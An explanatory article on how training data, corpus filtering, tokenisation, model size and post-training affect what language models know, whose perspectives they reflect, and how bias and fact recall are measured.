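# How training data, model size and training method shape what language models represent

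## What does it mean for a language model to represent something?

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use large language models to write answers by picking a likely next word, adding it to the text, and repeating until the answer is complete. Developers build a model by gathering a large body of text, called the corpus, and adjusting the model until its predictions fit that text. The choice of text, the size of the model and the method used to adjust it therefore affect what the model can state about the world and whose perspective its answers resemble.

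Researchers use the word "represent" for several different results of this process. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of the process itself.

### Next-token prediction

Models read and predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, as *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) sets out in its definitions:

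$$p(x_1,\dots,x_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}p(x_k\mid x_1,\dots,x_{k-1})$$

A program that can predict one token at a time can assign a probability to any text. It computes each prediction from the preceding tokens using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters is the model's size, usually billions in current models. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training then repeats a short loop. The model predicts each next token in a stretch of the corpus, the training program measures the error against the actual token, and a rule called the optimiser (Adam and Muon are widely used) adjusts the parameters slightly in a direction that should reduce the error.

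Cross-entropy loss measures the model's error. For a single token it is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. The loss is 0.69 nats when $q$ is 0.5 and 4.6 nats when $q$ is 0.01. The training loss is the average over the corpus.

Which predictions make that average as small as possible? Take one context $s$. Let $p(w\mid s)$ be the share of cases in which token $w$ follows $s$ in the corpus, and $q(w\mid s)$ the model's probability for it. The average loss in that context splits into two parts:

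$$-\sum_w p(w\mid s)\ln q(w\mid s)=H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first part, the entropy $H(p)$, depends only on the corpus. No model's loss can fall below it, because the text is not fully predictable; *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) gives the same minimum. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities lie from the corpus's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical, so the best possible predictor is a copy of the corpus's conditional distribution. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) states as a proposition that the minimum is unique and matches the true distribution in every context that the corpus contains.

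Suppose ten documents contain the same unfinished sentence, and seven complete it with X and three with Y. A predictor that gives X the probability $q$ has an average loss of $-0.7\ln q-0.3\ln(1-q)$. Setting the slope to zero gives $q=0.7$, where the loss is about 0.61 nats, compared with 0.69 at $q=0.5$ and 0.76 at $q=0.9$. The loss doesn't depend on whether X is true. Even if Y is the correct answer, a predictor that gives Y a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 1.64, and training will push it towards giving X a probability of 0.7.

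The ten documents need not look alike to a model, though, because it conditions on all the earlier text, which often shows what kind of document this is. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) examined a set of news articles in which annotators had marked each mention of an event as true or false. About 2.1% of the mentions were false, but two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. Because falsehoods cluster in this way, a model can lower its loss by picking up signs of an unreliable source. The 0.7 in the toy case is an average across documents, and the best prediction for X might be 0.95 after a paragraph in the style of an encyclopaedia and 0.1 after a conspiracy post.

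*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) reports an experiment close to the toy case. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and measured the correct solution's share of the total probability given to it and all the wrong solutions. Pure copying of frequencies would give 50%. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution's share was between 49% and 51% in models from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. When the false rule appeared in 80% of the examples, the model favoured the more common false answer in 90% of pairs. When the errors were random, the correct solution's share was 59% at 86 million parameters and about 55–57% in the larger models. Correct solutions therefore had a modest advantage over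 scattered errors, but generally none over errors that agreed with one another. One consistent rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, was an exception at 56%, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for it. These are small models trained on artificial arithmetic, but the results fit the theory fairly well.

### Why real models miss the optimum

No real model reaches the minimum. Saunshi and colleagues attribute this to limits of expressivity, statistics and optimisation, which correspond roughly to the model's parameters, its training data and the optimiser.

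*Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) shows that a model with $k$ parameters and a vocabulary of $\omega$ tokens cannot exactly match more than $k/(\omega-1)$ next-token distributions if those distributions are arbitrary. For 7 billion parameters and 100,000 tokens, that is about 70,000 contexts, and a modern corpus contains trillions of tokens. Models work despite this limit because language is not arbitrary. Similar contexts have similar continuations, so the same parameters can serve many of them. As a result, a prediction in a rare context depends heavily on what the corpus contains about more common contexts that resemble it.

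Training data is also limited, because most long stretches of text occur in it only once. After such a stretch, the corpus's distribution over the next token gives one token probability 1. Matching that distribution would mean memorising the corpus, which is of little use for new text. Facts can also appear only once, and some are arbitrary, meaning that a model can't work them out from patterns in the data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) shows that a model with well-calibrated probabilities must generate false claims about arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in training, even if the corpus contains no errors.

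The optimiser matters because many parameter settings can fit the training text equally well but still differ on other text. Theory has advanced furthest for very simple models. For example, *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) studies which solution gradient-based training selects when the only trainable part is a single matrix.

### From base model to assistant

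A model that only continues text is an awkward assistant, because a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. Developers therefore train models in stages, and this deliberate change is the largest departure from the corpus.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training stage for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Pre-training, the first and largest stage, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other text. Two shorter rounds of next-token prediction followed, one on 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and the other on long documents. These three stages produced the base model. Everything after that is post-training, which took about 9 days out of 56 in total for the first 32-billion-parameter assistant. The *Instella-MoE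 Technical Report* (2026) lists the same main stages for a newer open model, so the sequence has been fairly stable.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The loss is normally still cross-entropy, but the training text is a much smaller set of examples that the developers chose or wrote. In the next stage, preference optimisation, the model produces several answers to a prompt, people or an automatic grader judge which is better, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. One form of this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first fit a second model to the raters' choices and use its scores as the reward. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, points out that the procedure also penalises straying too far from the original model,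 because the model can otherwise drift into gibberish that scores well. Olmo 3 also went through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

Preference optimisation does not train the model to match the corpus's conditional distribution. In the toy case, if graders always prefer X, training raises the probability of X above 0.7, which narrows the range of answers.

Researchers can see the shift by measuring calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 70% are right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was correct. Base models were well calibrated when they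 answered in a word or a sentence, but post-trained models were not reliably so. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that base models are calibrated because pre-training reduces the loss. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70%, lowering that probability slightly would reduce the loss, and pre-training tends to make such easy improvements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes a similar argument and reproduces OpenAI's plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

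### Three senses of "represent"

In the plainest sense, a language model represents something if it holds information about it. A model represents Mongolian geography, for example, if it can answer questions about it correctly. A model's coverage is the range of facts, languages, places and groups about which it has correct information, and it can be very uneven. Ettinger and colleagues report that their main 32-billion-parameter model scored 86.4% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but 30.9% on PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. This gap overstates the difference in coverage, because the formats differ and guessing alone earns about 25% on MMLU. Still, none of the ten models they compared, including two with 70 billion parameters, scored above 37.2% on PopQA.

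A member of parliament represents voters in another sense, by standing for their views. A language model represents people in this sense when its answers resemble their perspective, meaning their opinions, values or framing. Resnik's discussion of human feedback provides an example. OpenAI's 2022 instructions to its raters counted "abusive, threatening, or offensive language" as potentially harmful, but people disagree about what is offensive, and a remark that is acceptable within a marginalised group may be unacceptable in public. The raters used their own judgement in such cases, and the model's later answers reflect it. In Resnik's account, the biases of a small group selected by the developers replace those of the enormous number of people who wrote the corpus. A model can have excellent coverage of a group, including its history and customs, and still answer from an outsider's perspective.

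In the third, technical sense, an internal representation is the pattern of numbers inside a model that stands for an input or a concept. Ravfogel and colleagues trained very small models on sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "France's capital, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". Either both attributes were correct or both were random. The models first memorised the pairings. Later in training, a plane separated their internal numbers after a correct first pair from those after a wrong one, so a simple classifier could tell the two apart. In this experiment, "true" means the attribute that appears most often with the subject in the training data, so the pattern looks like a representation of truth only in that sense. Such a pattern also doesn't determine what the model outputs. Ravfogel and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's answers disagreed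 with its internal encoding.

### Bias needs a standard

A bias is a systematic departure from some standard, so a claim of bias means little without a stated standard. The predictor that gives X a probability of 0.7 has no bias relative to the corpus, but it is badly off if the true answer is Y. If a survey finds that 40% of a country's adults believe X, the predictor overstates the belief by 30 points relative to that population. If the sentence is about a person, researchers can test for equal treatment by changing the person's sex or ethnicity and checking whether the probability changes. Researchers most often measure bias against true answers, a population's survey answers or equal treatment of groups, though whether any of these standards is objective is a separate question.

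The standards can also conflict. Resnik gives three statements about nurses, each statistically true in America today: a nurse is a healthcare worker, is likely to wear blue at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. It is acceptable to use the first two to guess who is a nurse, but in many settings it is unacceptable to assume that a woman in a dress at a party is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit, even where the statistics support it. Next-token prediction gives a model no way to distinguish the three statements, because the model learns only from how often words occur together. Resnik concludes that harmful bias is unavoidable in models of this design. The example alone does not establish this, since post-training does add norms from outside the corpus, though imperfectly.

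The idea that models learn human associations from their training text goes back to work on word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. The best-known study, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), adapted the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test that times how quickly people pair concepts. It measured how close the word vectors were instead of reaction times. The effect size is the difference between two groups of words in how much closer they are, on average, to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, divided by the standard deviation. Its maximum is 2.

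*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), the first draft of their paper, reports results for word vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50, and European American names were closer than African American names, with an effect size of 1.41. Some African American names from the original test were too rare in the corpus to use, which limited the measurement of bias. The vectors also tracked the share of women in 50 occupations, correlating at 0.90 with US labour statistics. This association is accurate when judged against employment figures, but it is a bias if the standard is equal treatment.

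The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?* (2021) reports the same tests on other sets of vectors, with an effect of only about 0.35 to 0.64 for the names but still roughly 0.8 to 1.4 for flowers and insects. Caliskan and colleagues used ready-made vectors, so they could show that the associations in web text resemble human ones, but not how selecting different text would have changed the vectors.

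## What gets into a training corpus, and what is filtered out?

Most pre-training text comes from the web, and developers discard most of what they collect. They filter it in steps, and each step can remove a larger share of one kind of text than of another. Suppose 90% of the pages in a crawl are of a common kind and 10% are of a rare kind, and a filter keeps 30% of the common pages and 10% of the rare ones. Out of every 100 pages, 27 common pages and 1 rare page remain, so the rare kind's share falls from 10% to about 3.6%.

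Further filters compound the loss of rare pages. If a filter keeps a share $k_r$ of rare pages and $k_c$ of common pages, the ratio of rare to common pages changes by the factor $k_r/k_c$. In the example, the ratio falls from 1:9 to 1:27. Two more filters with the same pass rates would lower it to 1:243, leaving rare pages as 0.4% of the total. Real filters often remove the same pages, so the combined loss may be smaller. An audit of a single filter can't measure that combined loss.

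### From crawl to plain text

The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots. Its crawler follows links and saves the pages it reaches, unless a site's owner has opted out. People who publish little on the open web are therefore largely absent before any filtering starts.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) gave one of the first detailed accounts of a web training corpus in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. They examined C4, an English corpus of 156 billion tokens built from a web snapshot from April 2019. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of a sample of 175,000 pages. India had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03% as many, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. The real gap in authorship is probably smaller, because a Nigerian newspaper, for example, may rent a server in Virginia. The largest source of text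 was Google's patent site, where some of the English is machine-translated.

The next step is to extract the text. A web page's HTML code mixes the article with menus, advertisements and formatting, and a program called an extractor is designed to keep only the article. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three widely used extractors on the same crawl and put each output through the filters of DCLM, a current open English corpus. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one extractor, only 39% passed with more than one. For about a quarter of web domains, a single extractor supplied at least 60% of the surviving pages, so the choice of extractor changes which sites enter the corpus.

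This difference barely affects scores on standard language tests, which may be why it has drawn little attention, but it does affect scores on questions about tables. One of the extractors, jusText, generally deletes tables. When Li and colleagues added pages with tables to the training mix, a model trained on jusText's version scored 1.6% on a set of table questions, while a model trained on the version from another extractor, resiliparse, scored 11.9%. Better extraction can also raise general scores a little. *AICC* (2025) reports an average gain of 1.08 points from replacing a rule-based extractor with a trained model while leaving the later filters unchanged.

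### Language identification

Developers then sort pages by language with an automatic classifier. C4's builders dropped any page that their classifier rated less than 99% likely to be English. FineWeb, a newer English corpus of 15 trillion tokens, has a looser cutoff of 65%, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). C4, FineWeb and DCLM are meant to be in English, so other languages appear in them mainly through labelling errors and pages that mix languages.

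Builders of multilingual corpora depend on the classifier much more, and it works worst for the languages with the least text. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had volunteers label web text in 109 languages, then tested eight classifiers on it. They measured accuracy by F1 score, which combines the share of a language's lines that a classifier finds with the share of its labels for that language that are correct, up to a maximum of 100. GlotLID, which covers the most languages, averaged 96.5 on clean, professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on the web text, counting only languages it covers. The comparison is loose because the two sets contain different languages, but GlotLID's training text for many small languages is mostly the Bible, which has little in common with a web forum. Real accuracy is probably lower than these scores, because the volunteers labelled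 pages that existing tools had already picked out.

Even a very accurate classifier can fail on a rare language. GlotLID's false-positive rate averaged 0.006% over 1,351 languages. At that rate, in a crawl of a billion pages with 10,000 in some small language, it would wrongly label about 60,000 other pages as that language. Even if it also found every genuine page, six out of seven pages under that label would be in the wrong language.

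Language identification can also confuse closely related languages. *CHALIS* (2026) gives the example of "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), which is correct in both Czech and Slovak. It cites earlier audits that found that mistaking a smaller language for its more prominent relative is one of the most frequent errors in web corpora. The smaller language then loses text that the crawl had collected.

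English speakers can lose text at this step too. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used that page to infer each site's topic, country and, for individuals, occupation. They then ran ten filters on another page from the same site. One language classifier, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, although every page had already passed a first test for English. Some of the removed pages contained names that the classifier mistook for another language. Others were bilingual, and developers usually keep or remove a page as a whole. Pages from Asia still had the lowest English scores on all four language classifiers after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length.

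### Duplicates, blocklists and rules

The same text often appears at many web addresses. FineWeb used MinHash, a method that estimates how many short word sequences two pages share, to find near-copies, and kept one page from each group of close matches. This reduces the share of press releases, legal notices and other widely copied text in the corpus. It can also remove original pages that consist mostly of a shared template, such as small shops' product listings.

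Blocklists have received more scrutiny. C4's builders removed every document containing any word from a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep obscenities out of a search engine's suggestions. The figures in Dodge and colleagues' audit imply that this removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, presumably because longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into clusters by vocabulary, and only 31% were in mainly sexual clusters. Other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics. In small samples checked by hand, 22% of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were inoffensive.

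Dodge and colleagues also estimated each document's dialect with a statistical model trained on tweets. The blocklist removed 42% of documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07% of documents in the finished C4 corpus, which implies a share of only about 0.11% before the blocklist. The blocklist therefore made the scarcity worse, but most of it has some other cause, such as the make-up of the web, the earlier filters or a dialect model that fits web pages badly. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports similar scarcity across major datasets, with African American English making up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents.

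Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, repeated this kind of test with newer text and more filters. They identified people with Wikidata entries in five samples of about 100,000 English pages from the August 2024 crawl, then measured what share of the sentences about each group would be removed by each of seven filters. The word list used for C4 removed 4.2% of sentences about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men. The three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% for every group, though two of them removed at least three times as large a share for Western women as for Western men.

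In Stranisci and Hardmeier's figures, quality filters remove a larger share of text about men than about women, although they conclude that filtering affects women most. Quality filters also remove far more text than the other filters. One quality filter, which compares pages with a reference set of web text, removed 44.6% of text about Western men and 33.1% of text about Western women. The test covers only people notable enough for Wikidata, so it shows whom a corpus describes but provides little evidence about who wrote it.

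The same study surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones tend to describe their filters in general terms without releasing the code or the results. Almost everything outsiders know about filtering therefore comes from open corpora and reconstructions.

Simple rules about form can also remove good text. C4's builders deleted lines that didn't end in a punctuation mark, which removes most lists and much poetry. FineWeb's builders dropped that rule but kept C4's others. Rules designed for English may work badly for other languages. *Fanar* (2025), a report on an Arabic model, shows a high-quality Arabic article that fails one of C4's rules. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), on another Arabic model, says that its filters may discard a little useful text but that their net effect is strongly positive, because they remove much more noise.

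### Quality classifiers

Developers can't write rules that separate good pages from dull ones, so they also train classifiers to score quality. For its 2020 model GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish random web pages from a reference set of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from the forum site Reddit. Pages that resembled the reference set were more likely to stay in the corpus.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this classifier and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers. The score is the classifier's probability that an article is high quality. Holding other factors constant, a regression on 968 schools found that those in entirely urban counties scored 6.9 points higher than those in entirely rural ones. Scores were 1 point higher where local house prices were twice as high, and also 1 point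 higher where the share of adults with a degree was 17 percentage points larger. These effects are modest, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

Topic mattered more. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than articles about food. The score also matched other measures of quality poorly. Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, and prize-winning poetry and drama scored below fan fiction.

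Lucy and colleagues found the same dependence on topic across a much wider range of sites. When they kept only the top-scoring 10% of pages, a classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages kept 32% of those from news and media sites. When they removed the lowest-scoring 10%, a classifier with GPT-3's reference set removed 33% of pages by home inspectors. Nearly all the filters removed more pages by organisations than by individuals. A country's scores had no significant relationship with its GDP, so the link with wealth that Gururangan and colleagues found within the United States may not extend to comparisons between countries.

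Current classifiers use different standards, so these figures don't apply to them directly. For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, the language model Llama 3 scored sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and the developers trained a small classifier to reproduce its scores. Filtering on these scores removes most of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Keeping pages that score at least 3 leaves 1.3 trillion, and lowering the cutoff to 2 leaves 5.4 trillion.

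That judgement depends partly on style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reformatted documents to look like Wikipedia articles. For about 7% of them, the change led the FineWeb-Edu classifier to accept a document it would otherwise have excluded. The classifier also transfers badly to other languages. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that it worked poorly on Portuguese, so the dataset's developers trained their own version. They asked a model to grade specific properties, such as educational value, because its grades for general "quality" were inconsistent.

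### The case for filtering

Developers filter training data because a training run has a fixed amount of compute. Every token takes about the same amount to process, so a page of spam takes the place of something more useful. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 276 billion tokens each, changing only how much of the crawl the DCLM quality classifier let through. The model trained on the top 11% of pages scored 52.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, compared with 51.7% for the top 15% and 47.4% for the top 18%. Stricter filtering gave a large gain with no extra computing, although each figure comes from a single run.

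However, the gain depends on the test. On a broader average of language-understanding tasks, the same three models scored practically the same (47.4, 47.6 and 47.1). *SmolLM2* (2025) reports a similar split between two filtered corpora. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on exam-style benchmarks, while models trained on DCLM, which contains more conversational text, did better on two tests of common sense. Selecting text that resembles textbooks improves performance on questions that resemble textbook exercises. The measured benefit of filtering is real, but few of these benchmarks would detect a loss of coverage in areas such as local news, dialect or trade knowledge.

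### Mixing weights and tokenisers

After filtering, developers give each source a weight, which is the share of training tokens drawn from it. This weight can differ greatly from the source's share of the available text. If a collection of 10 billion tokens has a weight of 5% in a run of one trillion tokens, the model reads it five times. GPT-3's mix, as Dodge and colleagues list it, was about 60% filtered Common Crawl, 22% Reddit-linked pages, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia. SmolLM2's developers tried several ratios for their English web text and settled on 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM, which kept most of the strengths of both. Weights and filters can also change during training. *IMU-1* (2026), which describes a small model, reports raising the cutoff for educational web text from 2.75 to 3.2 in the second stage, which removed pages scoring between those values from the later part of training.

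The text then goes through a tokeniser, which splits it into tokens. Most developers build one by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text, as its tokens. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample, merges it into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Common English words soon become single tokens. A language that is rare in the sample gets few merges, so its words stay split into several tokens.

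The Amharic greeting *selam* has three letters in its own script, which computers store as nine bytes. A tokeniser with no merges for Amharic splits it into nine tokens, while "hello" usually takes one. The same amount of computation then covers less Amharic text, and the model has to predict more tokens correctly to produce each word. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.95, the whole word gets $0.95^9\approx0.63$. This splitting also complicates statistics on languages, because a heavily split language's share of a corpus looks larger in tokens than in words.

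Similar effects occur within English. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) traces a skew towards American English from training data through tokenisation to generated text. It also cites evidence that tokenisers break up personal names from under-represented groups more than other names.

### Removing a subject on purpose

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested what a model fails to learn when text is missing from its corpus, which audits of corpora don't show. To produce models without knowledge related to biological weapons, the researchers removed documents on the subject and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, using the same design and the same total of 550 billion tokens as for an unfiltered model. Their strictest filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. This removed 8.4% of the documents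 in the main training stage.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Removed subject, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Removed subject, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4% | 75.7% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8% | 55.9% |

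Random guessing scores 25% on the first three tests. The filtered model's score on the removed subject fell to that level when it could not compare the answers with one another. Its multiple-choice score stayed higher, perhaps because some wrong options are easy to spot without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues had already discarded questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may remain.

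General knowledge changed little. Scores on MMLU, which includes some biology, fell by 1.7 points. A variant that used a second classifier to keep wrongly flagged documents in the final training stage scored 44.8%, almost the same as the unfiltered model. LAMBADA scores varied by about 7 points between filtered versions, so small differences in the table mean little.

On a labelled test set, the word list found 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. The rest must have included ordinary biology and medicine, and standard benchmarks may not show what the models lost by not training on those documents.

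The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the removed subject when trained further on up to 300 million tokens about it. They could still answer questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, so filtering had kept facts out of the models without removing their ability to use facts supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the method works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which require no particular fact. Ordinary quality filters rarely remove a subject this completely. They reduce how often it appears, and the effect on a model's knowledge then depends on how many mentions it needs to learn a fact.

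## How do parameter count and repetition decide which facts a model knows?

Language models answer questions more accurately when their training corpus contains more documents on the subject. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) measured this by counting the pre-training documents that mention the entities in a quiz question and its answer. Accuracy rose with the count in models of up to 176 billion parameters, and the study found evidence that the relationship is causal. Larger models did better on rarely mentioned facts, but the study estimated that the models of the time would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions about them.

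Word-for-word copying follows a similar pattern. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that a model reproduces more of its training text if it is larger, if the text appeared more often in training, or if the prompt includes more of the original passage. Each relationship is log-linear, so every tenfold increase in size or repetition adds roughly the same amount of copying.

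### Why rare facts are hard to recall

Most facts are mentioned rarely, and these make up the long tail. Under Zipf's law, the $k$-th most common item appears with a frequency proportional to $k^{-a}$, where $a$ is usually a little above 1. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, estimated $a$ at 1.23 for 65,026 concepts in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly works, which means that the 1,000th most common concept appears about 1/4,900 as often as the first. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe web corpora as having the same steep distribution.

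One explanation for the trouble with rare facts pictures a model's internal representation of each concept as a direction in a space with many dimensions. If every concept had a dimension to itself, the concepts wouldn't interfere with one another. There are far more concepts than dimensions, so the model has to use overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. When it reads out one concept, it also picks up a little of the others:

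$$r_i=\langle v_i,v_i\rangle+\sum_{j\neq i}\langle v_i,v_j\rangle$$

The first term is the signal for concept $i$, and the sum is interference from all the other concepts. Two random directions in $N$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions and 0.005 for 40,000. More parameters allow more dimensions, which reduces the interference, and repetition in training strengthens the signal. In this account, a model recalls a fact when the signal exceeds the interference, so a small model recalls only frequent facts and a larger one also recalls rarer ones.

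Smith and colleagues use this picture to motivate a formula, but they say it doesn't prove the formula. The argument assumes that signal strength, usable dimensions and concept frequency all follow power laws, and they can't check each assumption separately with their data.

### A formula for size and frequency

To test the formula, they asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in OpenAlex, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automatic service checked the details of 8,913 references, and a language model judged whether each one was relevant. Multiplying the two scores gave a quality between 0 and 1. The formula is:

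$$\text{quality}=\sigma(\alpha\log_{10}P+\beta\log_{10}S+\gamma),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ is the number of works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Smith and colleagues fitted the formula to 16 dense models (models that use all their parameters for every token) with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and found $\alpha=1.48$, $\beta=0.46$ and $\gamma=-5.19$. These values give the following predicted scores.

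| Topic (works in OpenAlex) | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change (1,222,665) | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Mobile banking (17,971) | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Insecticide-treated bed nets for malaria (1,331) | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas (32) | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The middle of the curve is close to a straight line. In that range, a tenfold increase in parameters raises quality by about 0.22, and a tenfold increase in the literature on a topic raises it by about 0.08. Quality is therefore about 0.08 lower on a topic with a tenth as much literature, and a model needs $10^{0.08/0.22}\approx2.3$ times as many parameters to make up the difference. The S-curve's coefficients give a similar factor, about 2.0.

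Across the 16 dense models, size explains 42% of the variation and topic frequency adds 18%, for a total of 60%. Within single model families, together they explain 74–94%, but each of those fits uses only three to six models. Much of the remaining variation probably comes from training. Models with the same number of parameters differed in quality by up to 0.23, and Smith and colleagues suggest that cleaner or more relevant training data strengthens the stored signal. The choice of optimiser may matter too.

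The measure of topic frequency is a proxy, because the developers of these models don't publish their training data. A larger literature may mean that each paper is mentioned more often, but it also contains more papers. A model asked for ten papers on health can pick the most famous of millions, whereas one asked about rural school dropout has 32 to choose from. The effect of $S$ may therefore partly reflect a wider choice.

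Citation counts give cleaner evidence about repetition because the comparison includes only papers that the models recalled. The papers that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The larger model recalled less famous work, as the theory predicts. The smallest models reused templates. For example, Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters, gave nine references on political science, and eight were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years.

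The formula is least reliable far outside the tested range. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest tested model of known size, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on rural school dropout, but their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are more than 80 times the size of the largest model used to fit the formula.

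The study is also observational and covers only English references. Its first author co-founded the reference-checking service, but the other four authors ran the comparison with human reviewers, which showed 94% agreement.

### How many facts fit in a model?

Parameter count also limits how much information a model can store. Researchers measure this capacity in bits. Storing one of $D$ equally likely values takes $\log_2 D$ bits, so a year within a 500-year range takes about 9 bits.

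In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. This minimum was about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in varied wording, and about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times. The models could use the facts to answer questions as well as recite them.

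At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Their data can be used to calculate a rough upper limit on the number of facts such a model can store. Each biography contains about 47 bits, excluding the person's name and pronoun: 16 for the birth date, 8 each for the birth city, university and employer, and 7 for the major. The place of work adds nothing because it follows from the employer. Dividing 14 billion by 47 gives about 300 million people, or 1.5 billion separate facts. This limit assumes the model stores nothing else, not even names, and it halves if each fact appears only 100 times in training.

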